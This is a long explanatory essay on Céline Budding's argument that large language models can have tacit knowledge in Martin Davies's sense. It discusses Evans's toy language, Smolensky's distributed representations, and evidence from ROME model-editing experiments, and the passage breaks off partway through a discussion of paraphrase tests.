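# Céline Budding on tacit knowledge in large language models

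## What does the paper claim, and what does it mean by tacit knowledge?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on text, mainly by predicting the next word or word-piece. Given the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", a reasonably good one continues with "Paris". People often say that such a model knows where the Eiffel Tower is. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025), the philosopher Céline Budding asks what this could mean and whether it is ever true. Budding argues that LLMs can have tacit knowledge, in a sense that the philosopher Martin Davies set out in 1990. Roughly, a system has tacit knowledge of a rule when the causal structure that produces its behaviour mirrors the rule, but the system does not store the rule as a statement.

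Budding wrote the paper at Eindhoven University of Technology, and it appeared online on 10 April 2025 in *Philosophy of Science*, volume 92, issue 4. Budding argues that the design of LLMs lets them meet Davies's conditions for tacit knowledge, provided that one condition is loosened. A more tentative claim is that some LLMs probably have such knowledge already. The evidence for this, which Budding calls preliminary, comes from experiments in which researchers edited a fact inside a model and checked how its answers changed. Davies himself had denied that neural networks of the relevant kind qualify, so Budding is using his account to argue against his own conclusion.

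Budding mostly leaves grammar aside because she considers the evidence that LLMs represent grammatical rules already fairly robust. The paper focuses on "semantic rules", meaning representations of facts or other propositions that help to cause the model's outputs. A fact such as the Eiffel Tower being in Paris can be called a "rule" in the sense that it supplies the answer to many different prompts.

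### From prompt to answer

Most current LLMs use a network design called the transformer. An embedding layer represents each word or word-piece of the prompt as a list of numbers (a vector), called an embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of transformer blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which brings in information from other positions in the text, so that what the model computes at the word "in" can depend on "Eiffel Tower" earlier in the text. Each block also has a fully connected MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which processes each position separately. Finally, an output layer gives every word in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. A chatbot repeats this procedure until it has a sentence or an essay.

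Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how strongly one unit affects another, to improve its predictions. Nobody types in a fact about Paris. Nobody can find that fact by reading through the weights either, because neural networks generally use distributed representation, in which a pattern over many units represents one thing and each of those units also helps represent other things.

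Good performance doesn't show what a network has learned. Budding gives the example of an image classifier that labelled pictures of horses correctly. Every horse picture in its training set contained a watermark, and the classifier was responding to the watermark. The test pictures came from the same collection, so the problem didn't show up in its score.

### Explicit knowledge, conformity and the space between them

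Budding follows Davies in approaching tacit knowledge from two sides, one stronger and one weaker.

Explicit knowledge is a rule or fact stored as a statement that the system looks up and uses. The standard example is an expert system such as Cyc, a 1980s project whose programmers wrote a large base of facts and rules by hand. If such a system contains the statement "Paris is the capital of France" and a user asks for the capital of France, the system finds the statement and returns "Paris". The stored statement helps cause the answer, so citing it explains the answer. Neural networks have no explicit knowledge in this sense. Their weights determine how they process an input, and they have no separate store of statements to consult.

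Conforming to a rule requires much less than tacitly knowing it. A system conforms to a rule if its behaviour matches the rule, whatever produces the behaviour. Budding imagines a network that correctly sorts pictures of cats and dogs. It conforms to the rule that pointy ears mean cat and floppy ears mean dog, and equally well to the rule that slitted pupils mean cat and round pupils mean dog. Showing the network an odd animal, such as a dog with floppy ears and slitted pupils, would help in choosing between these descriptions, but the chosen one would still only describe what the network does. It would not identify what inside the network produces the behaviour, so an engineer would not know what to change. Two networks can also conform to exactly the same rules while working in very different ways.

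Tacit knowledge is meant to cover cases where a system stores no statement of a rule, but the rule describes a structure inside the system that is causally responsible for its behaviour.

Research on reading aloud gives a fairly concrete example. People can pronounce made-up words they have never seen, so they must rely on more than memory for whole words. The psychologist Sally Andrews, in *What connectionist models can (and cannot) tell us*, uses Davies's 1990 paper to sort the competing models of this ability. A system that pronounces new letter strings by the regularities of English has knowledge of rules in the least demanding sense, however it is built. Some models have explicit knowledge because they contain spelling-to-sound rules and a procedure that picks the right one. Others contain no rules, only layers of units wired to stand for whole words and parts of words. Every word with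 a given part activates the same unit, so the parts of the input have a causal role in fixing the output, which is knowledge in the intermediate sense. Andrews adds that experiments had failed to distinguish these last two kinds of model. This is roughly what one should expect if the models differ in their machinery and the experiments measure only pronunciation.

Budding is less definite about the upper boundary, between tacit and explicit knowledge. One suggestion is that an observer can read an explicit rule off the system, whereas finding a tacit one takes special tools and a good deal of interpretation. Another is that knowledge is tacit only if it is impossible in principle to describe the relevant internal structure in terms of meaning. Suppose a network has learned that verbs agree with their subjects, and researchers use such tools to locate the part responsible and describe what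 it encodes. The network's knowledge is then tacit by the first criterion but explicit by the second.

Both tests have problems. Under the effort test, a rule could stop being tacit merely because the tools improved. Under the in-principle test, finding the structure that encodes the Eiffel Tower's location would show that the knowledge was explicit after all, which Budding would hardly want. Budding then turns to the empirical question of whether anyone can find such structures. For that question, the simpler contrast is enough, between a statement that the system looks up and a structure that produces its output without one.

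### Chomsky's claim and Quine's challenge

The idea of tacit knowledge came into this debate from linguistics. In the 1960s Noam Chomsky proposed that speakers know the grammar of their language, and that this knowledge guides how they speak and understand, even though hardly anyone can state the rules. One worry is that the rules merely describe what speakers do. *Knowledge of Language*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a cyclist rounding a corner. Complicated equations correctly describe the cyclist's movements, but it doesn't follow that the cyclist knows them.

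W. V. Quine sharpened the worry in 1970. Many different sets of grammatical rules can allow exactly the same sentences, so a speaker's behaviour can fit all of them. If the speaker could state one set, that would be a reason to say they follow it. But the knowledge is supposed to be tacit, so the speaker can't state any of the sets, and it is unclear what makes one of them the set the speaker knows.

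The same problem arises for theories of meaning. Philosophers influenced by Donald Davidson describe the meanings of a language with a theory whose axioms give the meanings of words. The theorems that follow from these axioms give the conditions under which whole sentences are true. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, different sets of axioms can yield the same theorems. A speaker who understands every sentence correctly has shown a grasp of the theorems, but it is unclear what could show that the speaker grasps one set of axioms rather than another.

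### A language with 100 sentences

The Oxford philosopher Gareth Evans answered this challenge in his essay "Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge", and Davies extended the answer. Evans uses a language small enough to survey completely, with ten names (*a*, *b*, *c* and so on) and ten predicates (*F*, *G*, *H* and so on). Each sentence consists of one predicate and one name, so there are 100 sentences. In this language, *a* names John, *b* names Harry, *F* means "is bald" and *G* means "is happy".

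Theory T1 has 100 axioms, one for each sentence. The axiom for "*Fa*" is that this sentence is true if and only if John is bald. The axiom for "*Fb*" has Harry in place of John, the axiom for "*Ga*" has "happy" in place of "bald", and the other 97 follow the same pattern.

Theory T2 has 20 axioms, one for each word:

- "*a*" refers to John, and similarly for the other nine names.
- A sentence made of "*F*" and a name is true if and only if what the name refers to is bald, and similarly for the other nine predicates.

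(A version that states the rule for combining names and predicates separately has 21 axioms.) In T2, the truth condition of "*Fa*" follows from two axioms. The axiom for *F* requires the thing named to be bald, and the axiom for *a* identifies that thing as John, so "*Fa*" is true if and only if John is bald. T1 includes this result as an axiom. The two theories give the same truth conditions for all 100 sentences, and someone who understands the language conforms to both.

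Evans proposed reading the axioms as claims about what happens inside the speaker. Knowing T2 tacitly means having 20 states, one for each name and each predicate. When the speaker understands a sentence containing *a*, the state for *a* combines with the state for the sentence's predicate. Knowing T1 tacitly means having 100 separate states, one for each sentence.

A "state" here must be a cause, not just a disposition such as the speaker's tendency to take any sentence containing *a* as being about John. A speaker with 100 unconnected states also has that tendency, simply because he understands each of the ten sentences in which *a* occurs. If the tendency were enough, both speakers would know T2 and Quine's question would arise again. Evans therefore required a single underlying state that explains why the speaker responds as he does to all ten. Davies put this more generally, saying that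 where the theory derives several theorems from a common axiom, the speaker's understanding of the corresponding sentences must have a common cause.

Once the theories are claims about causes, evidence can count for or against them. If an injury destroys whatever the speaker has for *a*, a speaker built like T2 loses all ten sentences containing *a* and keeps the other 90. If the state for *F* goes too, the total loss is 19, because "*Fa*" belongs to both groups. In a speaker built like T1, each of the ten *a*-sentences can disappear without the others. When a T2 speaker learns an eleventh name from one or two sentences, ten new sentences become intelligible, while a T1 speaker has to acquire ten new states. If a T2 speaker comes to think that *a* names someone else, that one change alters the understanding of all ten sentences.

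None of these tests is decisive alone. Ten separate states might happen to be next to one another in the brain, so that one injury removed them all, and a clever enough learning method could set up ten separate states from a single example. Still, we can use the tests to answer Quine's question without requiring the speaker to state any rules. The speaker knows T2 rather than another theory because of how the speaker is put together, and we can be wrong about that.

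This answer separates theories that differ in structure, as T1 and T2 do, but it does less to separate two theories with the same structure that assign different meanings. David Balcarras (2023) raises a recent version of this difficulty in *Functionalism and tacit knowledge of grammar*. Balcarras argues that if tacitly knowing a grammar is being in a computational state that plays a certain causal role, then a speaker who tacitly knows one grammar also tacitly knows many others, which disagree with the first about what expressions mean, how they are structured and even how they sound. If this is right, either tacit knowledge does not determine what a speaker's words mean, or it is something other than a computational state with a causal role. Balcarras leans towards the first option but does not claim to have established it.

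This is a serious problem for anyone who wants tacit knowledge to be the source of meaning, as followers of Chomsky often do. It seems less serious for Davies's account of networks and for Budding's use of it, because Davies and Budding take the meanings of the inputs and outputs as given and ask whether the structure of the machinery in between matches the structure of those meanings.

### Davies's three conditions

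Davies returned to tacit knowledge in several papers. In one from 1987 he works with Evans's example, and in one from 1989 he lists ways in which tacit knowledge differs from the ordinary kind. Budding takes the conditions from his 1990 paper in *Intellectica*, "Knowledge of Rules in Connectionist Networks" ("connectionist" was the usual word for neural-network research at the time). The three conditions are semantic description, causal systematicity and syntactic structure.

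Budding explains them with a toy network whose only outputs are "Paris" and "Berlin". Its inputs are prompts about tourist attractions, such as "The Brandenburg Gate is located in" or "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to". The trained network completes all the prompts correctly, so it conforms to the rules about where the attractions are.

Semantic description is the condition that one can describe the system's inputs and outputs as meaning something. Neither Davies nor Budding says in detail what this takes. For an LLM it seems easy to satisfy, since words refer to things by convention. Describing inputs by their meaning also reveals patterns. "The Eiffel Tower is the main tourist attraction in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, you have to travel to the city of" have little in common as strings of letters, but their meanings show that both call for the same fact.

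Causal systematicity is the main condition, and it applies the lesson of the 100 sentences. For a group of input-output transitions that share a pattern of meaning, Davies asks whether the system contains "a component mechanism or processor that operates as a causal common factor" for all of them. If it does, the process is causally systematic relative to that pattern. In the toy network, one internal component would help produce "Paris" for every prompt about the Eiffel Tower, another would help produce "Berlin" for every prompt about the Brandenburg Gate, and so on.

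A network could instead memorise its prompts one by one, with a separate route from each input to its output. This network is the counterpart of the speaker with 100 states, and it does exactly as well on those prompts as the systematic network. Budding's reply to Quine, as applied to machines, is that researchers can tell the two networks apart by intervention, which means deliberately changing a model's internal activations or weights and observing the effect on its output. The test is much like the one for speakers, but it doesn't depend on an injury occurring. Changing a causal common factor for the Eiffel Tower should change the answers to all the Eiffel Tower prompts but not those about the Brandenburg Gate, whereas changing one route in the memorising network should affect only a single prompt.

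The words "relative to that pattern" matter because a process can be systematic in one respect and not in another. Evans's T2 speaker has a common factor for each *word*, and these factors combine to yield sentences. Budding's toy network needs a common factor only for each *fact*, shared by the different ways of asking about it. It doesn't need separate components for "Eiffel Tower" and "is located in" that could be recombined with other components. So Budding's standard is lower than Evans's, at least as the toy network illustrates it, and a model could meet it with much less internal structure than Evans's speaker has.

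Davies also does not require the common factor to have a meaning that an observer could put into words, and Budding follows him in this. The inputs and outputs must have such a meaning, but what lies between them only has to be arranged in a way that matches.

The remaining condition, syntactic structure, requires inputs alike in meaning to share a syntactic property. Davies uses this term for a physical property of an input that determines how the system processes it, not for anything grammatical. In the toy network, the property could be one unit, or one pattern of activation, that is present whenever the prompt is about the Eiffel Tower and absent otherwise. The condition is needed because a mechanism cannot respond to meaning directly. The shared subject of two prompts can affect how a machine processes them only if something physical in both inputs corresponds to that subject and steers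 them to the same component.

The three conditions are not independent. Causal systematicity requires semantic description, because without it there are no patterns of meaning for the processing to be systematic about. Syntactic structure links those patterns to the mechanism that does the processing. Davies considers it indispensable because, if inputs alike in meaning share no physical property, nothing guarantees that they will engage the same component, and causal systematicity fails. Davies judged that the inputs to networks with distributed representation do not meet the syntactic condition, which Budding loosens.

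## Can a neural network meet the conditions that Davies set?

Davies says no, at least for networks with distributed representation, because such a network has no fixed way of representing anything. In a classical program, the symbol for coffee is the same whether the program is processing "drinking coffee" or "a cup of coffee". In a network, coffee corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and the pattern differs somewhat between the two phrases. This is called the "dimension shift", an idea from the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, who held that a network's units stand for features much finer than the concepts people use.

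Smolensky (1988), in *On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism*, uses an example suggested by the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. It derives a network's representation of coffee by subtracting the network's pattern for a cup without coffee from its pattern for a cup with coffee. In Smolensky's deliberately crude version, the units stand for features such as "hot liquid", "burnt odor", "upright container with a handle" and "brown liquid contacting porcelain". The subtraction removes the container and leaves a hot brown liquid that smells burnt and touches porcelain. This is, in a sense, coffee as found in a cup. Starting with a can, a tree or a man with coffee would give quite a different pattern.

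Davies's argument, as Budding reports it, goes as follows:

1. The pattern for coffee varies with context, so no single pattern is present in every input about coffee.
2. Inputs about coffee therefore lack the shared physical property that the syntactic condition requires.
3. An input's physical properties determine how the network processes it. Without a shared property, different coffee inputs may engage different processes.
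4. So there is no causal common factor for all of them. The network is not causally systematic with respect to coffee, and it has no tacit knowledge of rules about coffee.

Even a good deal of overlap between the patterns does not by itself refute step 1, because things can overlap in pairs without all sharing a feature. Suppose coffee in a cup is liquid and smells burnt, coffee in a can smells burnt and comes in small pieces, and coffee on a tree comes in small pieces and is red. The first and second share a feature, as do the second and third, but no feature belongs to all three. Smolensky himself speaks of a family resemblance.

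The move from step 3 to step 4 is more doubtful. Different coffee inputs *may* engage different processes, but it doesn't follow that they do. A trained network might send all of them through the same component even though nothing guaranteed in advance that it would.

Smolensky thought something like this does happen. He argued that what the coffee patterns have in common is directly responsible for the network processing them in similar ways. Their similarity therefore plays almost the same role as exact sameness in a symbolic system. In 1989, Davies quoted Smolensky's remark that the patterns are not identical but have much in common, but he did not quote the sentence in which Smolensky draws this conclusion. Budding's reply to Davies is close to that sentence.

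### Nearness instead of identity

Budding keeps semantic description and causal systematicity as Davies stated them but weakens the syntactic condition. In the Paris-Berlin toy network, Budding requires only that the embedding layer place the Eiffel Tower prompts near one another in vector space, and that this lead the network to process them through a shared mechanism. The prompts no longer need to share an identical property.

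Three invented vectors show what nearness without identity amounts to. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but three are enough here:

- "The Eiffel Tower is located in": (0.9, 0.4, 0.1)
- "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to": (0.8, 0.5, 0.3)
- "The Brandenburg Gate is located in": (0.1, -0.3, 0.9)

Cosine similarity is a common measure of how near two vectors are. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. It is calculated by multiplying the vectors position by position, adding up the results, and dividing by the product of the vectors' lengths. The similarity is 0.95 / 0.98, or about 0.97, for the two Eiffel Tower prompts, and 0.06 / 0.94, or about 0.06, for the first Eiffel Tower prompt and the Brandenburg Gate prompt. The two Eiffel Tower vectors are clearly near each other, even though they differ in every position.

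Budding thinks LLMs are better placed here than the networks Davies had in mind, for two reasons. First, the layers of older networks differed mainly in their weights and size, whereas a transformer has specialised layers, including one for embeddings. Second, training gives words with similar meanings similar embeddings. This fits the distributional hypothesis, an idea from 1950s linguistics that words which occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Budding cites studies in which embeddings reflect, among other things, which colours resemble each other. She calls the embedding layer "a kind of semantic categorizer" and considers the weaker condition functionally equivalent to Davies's.

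Budding's argument may depend less on architecture than she suggests. If Smolensky was right about the coffee patterns, plenty of networks from the 1980s also placed similar inputs near one another and processed them similarly, so they would meet the weakened condition too. In that case, Davies's denial was too strong even when he made it. The main change since then is that researchers can now intervene on large trained networks and see whether the processing is shared.

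### Is an approximate match enough?

Davies granted the overlap in 1989 and concluded that descriptions of networks as having tacit knowledge are "at best, approximately correct". So he and Budding disagree more about whether an approximate match is good enough than about what networks are like.

On another view from the same period, approximation is a reason not to credit a network with tacit knowledge. In *Connectionism, competence, and explanation* (1990), the philosopher Andy Clark calls this the standard "Newtonian" account of networks and credits it to Smolensky. Newton's laws describe everyday objects very well even though the underlying physics is different. On this account, a classical theory of some ability, such as a grammar, likewise describes an idealised part of what a network does, but the network does not behave as it does because it knows the theory, explicitly or tacitly.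 Clark contrasts this with a "rogue" account, on which one system, or one aspect of a single system, does embody the knowledge.

"Approximately correct" could mean two things. A rule might roughly fit a network's behaviour while nothing inside the network corresponds to the rule. This is only rough conformity, which Budding distinguishes from tacit knowledge. Or the network might contain a component that helps produce nearly all of its answers about the Eiffel Tower and also affects a few other answers. Such a component would explain most of the Eiffel Tower answers, and an engineer could change it. Budding needs a component of this kind, which puts her on the rogue side of Clark's contrast.

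Whether "nearly all" is enough depends on what the account is for. Davies was partly interested in whether networks could model the human mind. He argued that strict causal systematicity in cognitive processes would be a problem for the connectionist programme, and a network that is almost systematic doesn't solve that problem. Budding wants to explain, and sometimes correct, what LLMs do. A component with a few exceptions seems good enough for that, just as a doctor can treat a disease whose cause produces the usual symptoms in most patients but not all.

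The drawback is that tacit knowledge becomes a matter of degree, and Budding doesn't say what degree is enough. It seems reasonable to say that a model has tacit knowledge of where the Eiffel Tower is if one component handles 95 of 100 ways of asking, but it is unclear whether 55 would be enough.

Loosening the syntactic condition probably loosens causal systematicity too. For Davies, the property that inputs share ensures that they engage the same component. If the inputs are only roughly alike, we should expect the processing to be only roughly shared, and Budding does accept imperfect editing results as evidence for causal systematicity. On a page about an earlier stage of her project, *Do large language models have conceptual knowledge?*, she placed the difficulty in causal systematicity itself, which she called "not directly applicable" to LLMs because they are distributed. In the published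 paper she endorses causal systematicity as Davies defined it, but it might be clearer to say that she weakens both conditions.

### Which layer brings the prompts together?

Budding describes a word embedding as containing information about the word's context. This is true of the vectors in a transformer's later layers, where attention has added that information, but not of those from the embedding layer. The embedding layer is in effect a table with one fixed vector for each word-piece, so the vector for "coffee" is the same in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Some models also add a vector for the word's position in the text, but that vector doesn't depend on what the other words are.

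This changes how Davies's objection applies, in a way that Budding doesn't discuss. All prompts that name the Eiffel Tower contain the same word-pieces for the name, and so the same input vectors. They therefore share an identical physical property at the input, which meets Davies's condition without weakening it. His objection concerns patterns that vary with context, which in a transformer appear only after the input.

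"The Eiffel Tower is located in" and "The iron landmark built for the 1889 World's Fair in France stands in the city of" call for the same fact, but only the first prompt contains the tower's name. At the input, that prompt has much more in common with "The Brandenburg Gate is located in", which differs from it only in the name of the landmark. Comparing the fixed vectors would therefore tend to group the prompts by wording, when the condition needs them grouped by the fact they call for. The fixed vectors also don't distinguish different meanings of the same word. "Paris" has the same input vector in a sentence about France and in one about Paris, Texas.

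Budding's condition can cover paraphrases in general only if it applies to later layers. By the middle of the network, the model may have combined "iron landmark", "1889" and "World's Fair" into a vector close to the one it computes for "Eiffel Tower". Budding states the condition in terms of the embedding layer and the input vector space, but she leaves some room for this reading by citing evidence about embedding vectors "at various stages of processing".

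Neural networks generalise from old cases to new ones when the patterns for the two overlap. In *Does generalization in infant learning implicate abstract algebra-like rules?*, the psychologists McClelland and Plaut point out that a network can learn internal representations that overlap where the inputs do not. They were answering critics who had inferred that the inputs themselves must overlap, and their reply is a precedent for looking past the input to a network's internal representations.

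The condition still serves its purpose if we move it to the middle layers, because a similarity that arises there can steer prompts to a common component in a later layer. However, the move weakens Budding's claim that the design of LLMs satisfies the condition. Every transformer has an embedding layer, but whether a particular model brings the World's Fair prompt close to the Eiffel Tower prompts depends on what it has learned. We would have to check this for each model and perhaps for each fact.

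### From nearness to a common mechanism

Even if the prompts do end up close together at the right layer, it doesn't follow that the same mechanism processes them. We can use the invented vectors again to show why.

Suppose a unit adds the first two numbers of a vector and switches on if the total is above 1. It switches on for both Eiffel Tower vectors, which give 1.3, and stays off for the Brandenburg Gate vector, which gives -0.2. This unit could be part of a causal common factor for the Eiffel Tower. Suppose another unit switches on if the third number is above 0.2, whatever the other numbers are. It stays off for the first Eiffel Tower prompt (0.1) but switches on for the second (0.3) and for the Brandenburg Gate (0.9). The two Eiffel Tower vectors are as close as before, but this unit separates them and groups one with a prompt about another city. Nearness makes similar processing easier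 to achieve, since a small change in the input often makes only a small difference to what follows, but whether the processing is similar depends on the weights.

Two embeddings can also be close even though the model has to give different answers about the things they represent. The Eiffel Tower and the Brandenburg Gate are both famous landmarks in European capitals, and people write about them in similar ways. If the distributional hypothesis is right, their embeddings should be fairly close. To give different answers about them, the model needs some way of treating vectors on one side of a boundary alike and those on the other side differently, and closeness alone doesn't determine where the boundary is.

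Research on grammar gives a reason to take this gap seriously. Researchers often use a probe, a small classifier trained to read some property off a model's internal activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about that property. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) found in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* that probing for grammatical structure does not explain how well models do on tests of grammar. Grammar differs from facts about landmarks, but the result is a warning that the arrangement of a model's vectors may not show how the model produces its answers.

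Budding's condition requires both nearness and that this nearness lead to shared processing. She admits that it is difficult to confirm that the pathways are identical. Her evidence that they are at least similar is indirect: in intervention studies, editing one fact also changed a model's answers to paraphrases. Requiring shared processing makes the weakened condition safer but less independent of causal systematicity. If the only way to tell that inputs are alike in the right way is to find that a common mechanism processes them, then establishing causal systematicity already establishes that likeness, and the syntactic condition adds little.

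### Schröder's objections to Davies

In *Knowledge of Rules, Causal Systematicity, and the Language of Thought*, written long before LLMs, Schröder (1998) made two objections to Davies's conditions that bear on Budding's version.

Davies argued that if thought is causally systematic, then the input states of thinking have syntactic properties, and that this supports the hypothesis of a language of thought, in which thinking works on inner sentences made of word-like parts. Schröder replies that Davies's notion of a syntactic property is too weak for this conclusion, because a physical property that goes with a meaning and affects processing need not belong to anything like a sentence.

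This isn't a problem for Budding, because she doesn't claim that LLMs have a language of thought, and it may even help her. If a syntactic property can be something this modest, then "the first two numbers add up to more than 1" looks like a candidate. It is a physical property, both Eiffel Tower vectors have it, and in a network with the right unit it determines what happens next. A distributed network could then meet Davies's condition in its original form. Davies might object that this makes the condition trivial, since any inputs that a network treats alike share at least the property of being treated alike. But the first two numbers in each vector add up to 1.3 whether or not the network has a unit that responds to the total, so the property isn't just another way of describing how the network treats the vectors.

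Schröder's other objection is that Davies's criterion groups distributed networks with look-up tables. A look-up table has a separate entry for each input, so it has no causal common factor, and Davies finds none in distributed networks either. Schröder understandably considers this result counterintuitive. A table gives no answer for an input that is not in it, while a network can often answer a question with new wording because the question resembles inputs it was trained on.

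Budding's version avoids this result, which is a point in its favour. A look-up table still fails, as her memorising network does. A distributed network passes if similar inputs engage a common component, even though their patterns differ. But not every distributed network passes, and a large enough one might still have memorised many of its answers one at a time.

Schröder's own remedy is to revise causal systematicity, the condition that Budding leaves unchanged. He connects the revised condition with the idea that one physical structure can be the basis of several dispositions, as the free electrons in a metal make it conduct both heat and electricity. Applied to LLMs, the revised condition could easily be too permissive. All of a model's answers depend on the same large set of weights, so in a sense they all have a common basis, including those about the Eiffel Tower and those about the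 Brandenburg Gate. Budding needs a component specific to one group of answers.

Schröder also suggests that an implicit rule might be psychologically real without having causal effects. This might appeal to someone who thinks that LLMs know facts but have no separable component for each one. But Budding can't accept it without giving up the main use of her account, which is to identify the structures that cause a model's answers.

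## Do model-editing experiments show that a language model has tacit knowledge?

Model-editing experiments give some evidence that a language model has tacit knowledge, though probably less than Budding takes from them. If a model has a causal common factor for the Eiffel Tower's location, changing it to yield "Rome" should change all the answers about the tower and none about the Brandenburg Gate. Changing one memorised answer should affect only one prompt. If the answers about both landmarks become "Rome", the researchers have either changed something the model uses for cities in general or damaged the model.

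Budding checks the prediction against results that Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) published in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, rather than running her own experiments.

### How to move the Eiffel Tower

Meng and colleagues first looked for the parts of a model that matter when it recalls a fact. Their method, causal tracing, compares three runs of the same prompt:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the researchers record its internal activations.
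2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's name, which usually makes the model lose the answer.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put some of the recorded activations back, and measure how far the probability of the right answer recovers.

They ran this on 1,000 factual statements with GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The right word had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% in the corrupted run. Restoring a single activation at the last word-piece of the subject's name raised this to 15.0% at the best layer. Further tests suggested that the MLP layers in the middle of the network were the main source of this effect.

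An MLP layer contains two weight matrices, and Meng and colleagues treat the second as a memory. The first helps turn the model's representation of the subject into a vector called the key. The second turns the key into another vector, the value, which carries properties of the subject to later layers. If W is the second matrix and k is the key for the Eiffel Tower, then Wk is the value that leads the model to output "Paris".

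ROME (rank-one model editing) rewrites this memory. It calculates k by averaging over short texts that end with the subject's name. It then searches for a new value, v\*, that makes the model answer "Rome", with a penalty for changing what the model predicts after "The Eiffel Tower is a". Finally, it adjusts W so that k yields v\* while changing the values for other keys as little as possible.

A simplified version of the formula shows how far an edit spreads. If k has length 1, and we ignore a correction for how keys vary in ordinary text, the layer's output for any other key q changes by

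(k · q) × (v\* − Wk).

The second bracket is the full change from the old value to the new one, and k · q measures how much the two keys overlap. With k = (1, 0), a prompt whose key is (0, 1) gets none of the change, while one whose key is (0.6, 0.8) gets 60% of it. An edit to one MLP layer therefore changes that layer's output by different amounts for different prompts, although later layers may amplify or suppress the change.

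After such an edit, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, continued a prompt about getting from Berlin to the Eiffel Tower with directions for a train to Rome. It also placed the tower opposite the Vatican.

### Generalization and specificity

To measure this systematically, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements to insert into a model. Three of their scores matter here:

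- The efficacy score is the percentage of edits after which the new answer is more probable than the old one on the original prompt.
- The paraphrase score is the same percentage for rewordings, such as "To visit the Eiffel Tower, book a flight to".
- The neighbourhood score uses similar subjects for which the old answer is still right, such as the Louvre. It is the percentage of prompts on which the old answer remains more probable than the new one.

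| Model | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, after ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| GPT-J, after ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

Budding matches these scores to the two parts of the prediction. She treats a high paraphrase score (generalization) as evidence that the edit changed the outputs that depend on the component, and a high neighbourhood score (specificity) as evidence that it did not change other outputs. She says a network that was causally systematic for all inputs would score 100% on both. These models score lower, but she thinks they largely follow the expected pattern, and she concludes that the edited MLP module functions as "a kind of causal common factor".

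We need both scores because an edit can easily score high on one and low on the other. Meng and colleagues also tried ordinary fine-tuning, training one layer of GPT-J until the model gave the new answer. The model then scored 96.6 on paraphrase but only 10.3 on neighbourhood, so it was giving the new answer almost everywhere.

The specificity results are better than Budding suggests. She treats the distance from 100% as a sign that edits affect other facts, but GPT-2 XL scored only 78.1 before it was edited. The edits lowered the score by 2.7 points in that model and by 4.1 in GPT-J. The generalization results are a little worse than she suggests. In GPT-2 XL, the new answer led the old one by an average of 97.9 percentage points on the original prompt but by 62.7 on paraphrases, so the edit carries over to new wordings, but more weakly.

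Budding also writes that Meng and colleagues analysed only GPT-J, but they did most of their work on GPT-2 XL and got similar results when they edited two smaller GPT-2 models. The finding is therefore somewhat more general than she claims, although all of these models are now old.

### Was the fact there before the edit?

Tacit knowledge requires a component that was already helping to produce "Paris". ROME searches for a vector that will produce "Rome", and it could succeed at a place in the model that had little to do with the original answer. Similarly, if someone at a parcel depot puts a new address on every parcel for a certain customer, the parcels will go to that address. This shows that the parcels pass through the depot, but not that the depot determined where they were going before.

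Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that causal tracing barely helps predict where an edit will succeed. They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew, used causal tracing to see which layers carried each one, then edited the facts at different layers. If editing works by changing a stored fact, it should work best where tracing finds the fact. But ROME achieved over 96% of the maximum possible improvement in the new answer's probability at every layer they tried except the last. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%. At layer 6, where ROME usually edits GPT-J, the correlation between tracing results and editing success was slightly negative (-0.13).

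They also tried to make the two methods agree, for example by erasing a fact instead of replacing it. Across these variants and several editing methods, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation. They tentatively suggest that many layers *could* store a fact, that some happen to do so, and that an edit to another layer can override what those layers contribute.

Budding discusses this study and accepts that causal tracing may not reliably find the common factors. She suggests that a factor may extend over several layers, and says that Meng and colleagues seem to assume that a single layer stores a fact, which isn't quite their view. They found that restoring one MLP layer's output usually had a negligible effect, so they restored ten at a time, and they thought that information accumulates across layers. A factor spread over ten layers could still satisfy Davies, who says nothing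 about how compact it must be. But ROME changes only one layer, so its success doesn't show that the ten work as a unit.

I think Hase's result removes much of the support that Budding draws from successful edits, though it doesn't show that common factors don't exist. Interventions that use the model's own activations would give stronger evidence, because no search has created the effect. In one such case, Meng and colleagues copied a single activation from a sentence about the soccer player Megan Rapinoe into one about the basketball player Shaquille O'Neal, and GPT-2 XL's answer for O'Neal's sport changed from basketball to soccer. The copied activation must already have carried some information about Rapinoe's sport. To show a common factor, researchers would want to repeat this across many ways of asking about the same athlete.

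### A factor for the fact or for the name?

CounterFact's paraphrases always keep the exact wording of the subject's name, which makes the test easier than it looks. GPT models process text from left to right, so the activations at "Tower" cannot depend on anything that comes later. "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and "The Eiffel Tower was designed by" therefore produce exactly the same key at "Tower", and any prompt that starts with the name will engage the edited memory, whatever follows. A high paraphrase score isn't automatic, since the new value still has to work with different wordings of the question, but the prompts share the edited memory partly because they repeat the name and the model reads from left to right.

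Tests are more informative when the prompt leaves out the name of the edited subject. *But is it really in Rome?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes informal tests, mostly with GPT-2. After the Eiffel Tower edit, the model's answers changed only when the prompt contained the words "Eiffel Tower". An edit that gave cheese a false place of origin did not carry over to the French word "fromage", though it did carry over to some kinds of cheese.

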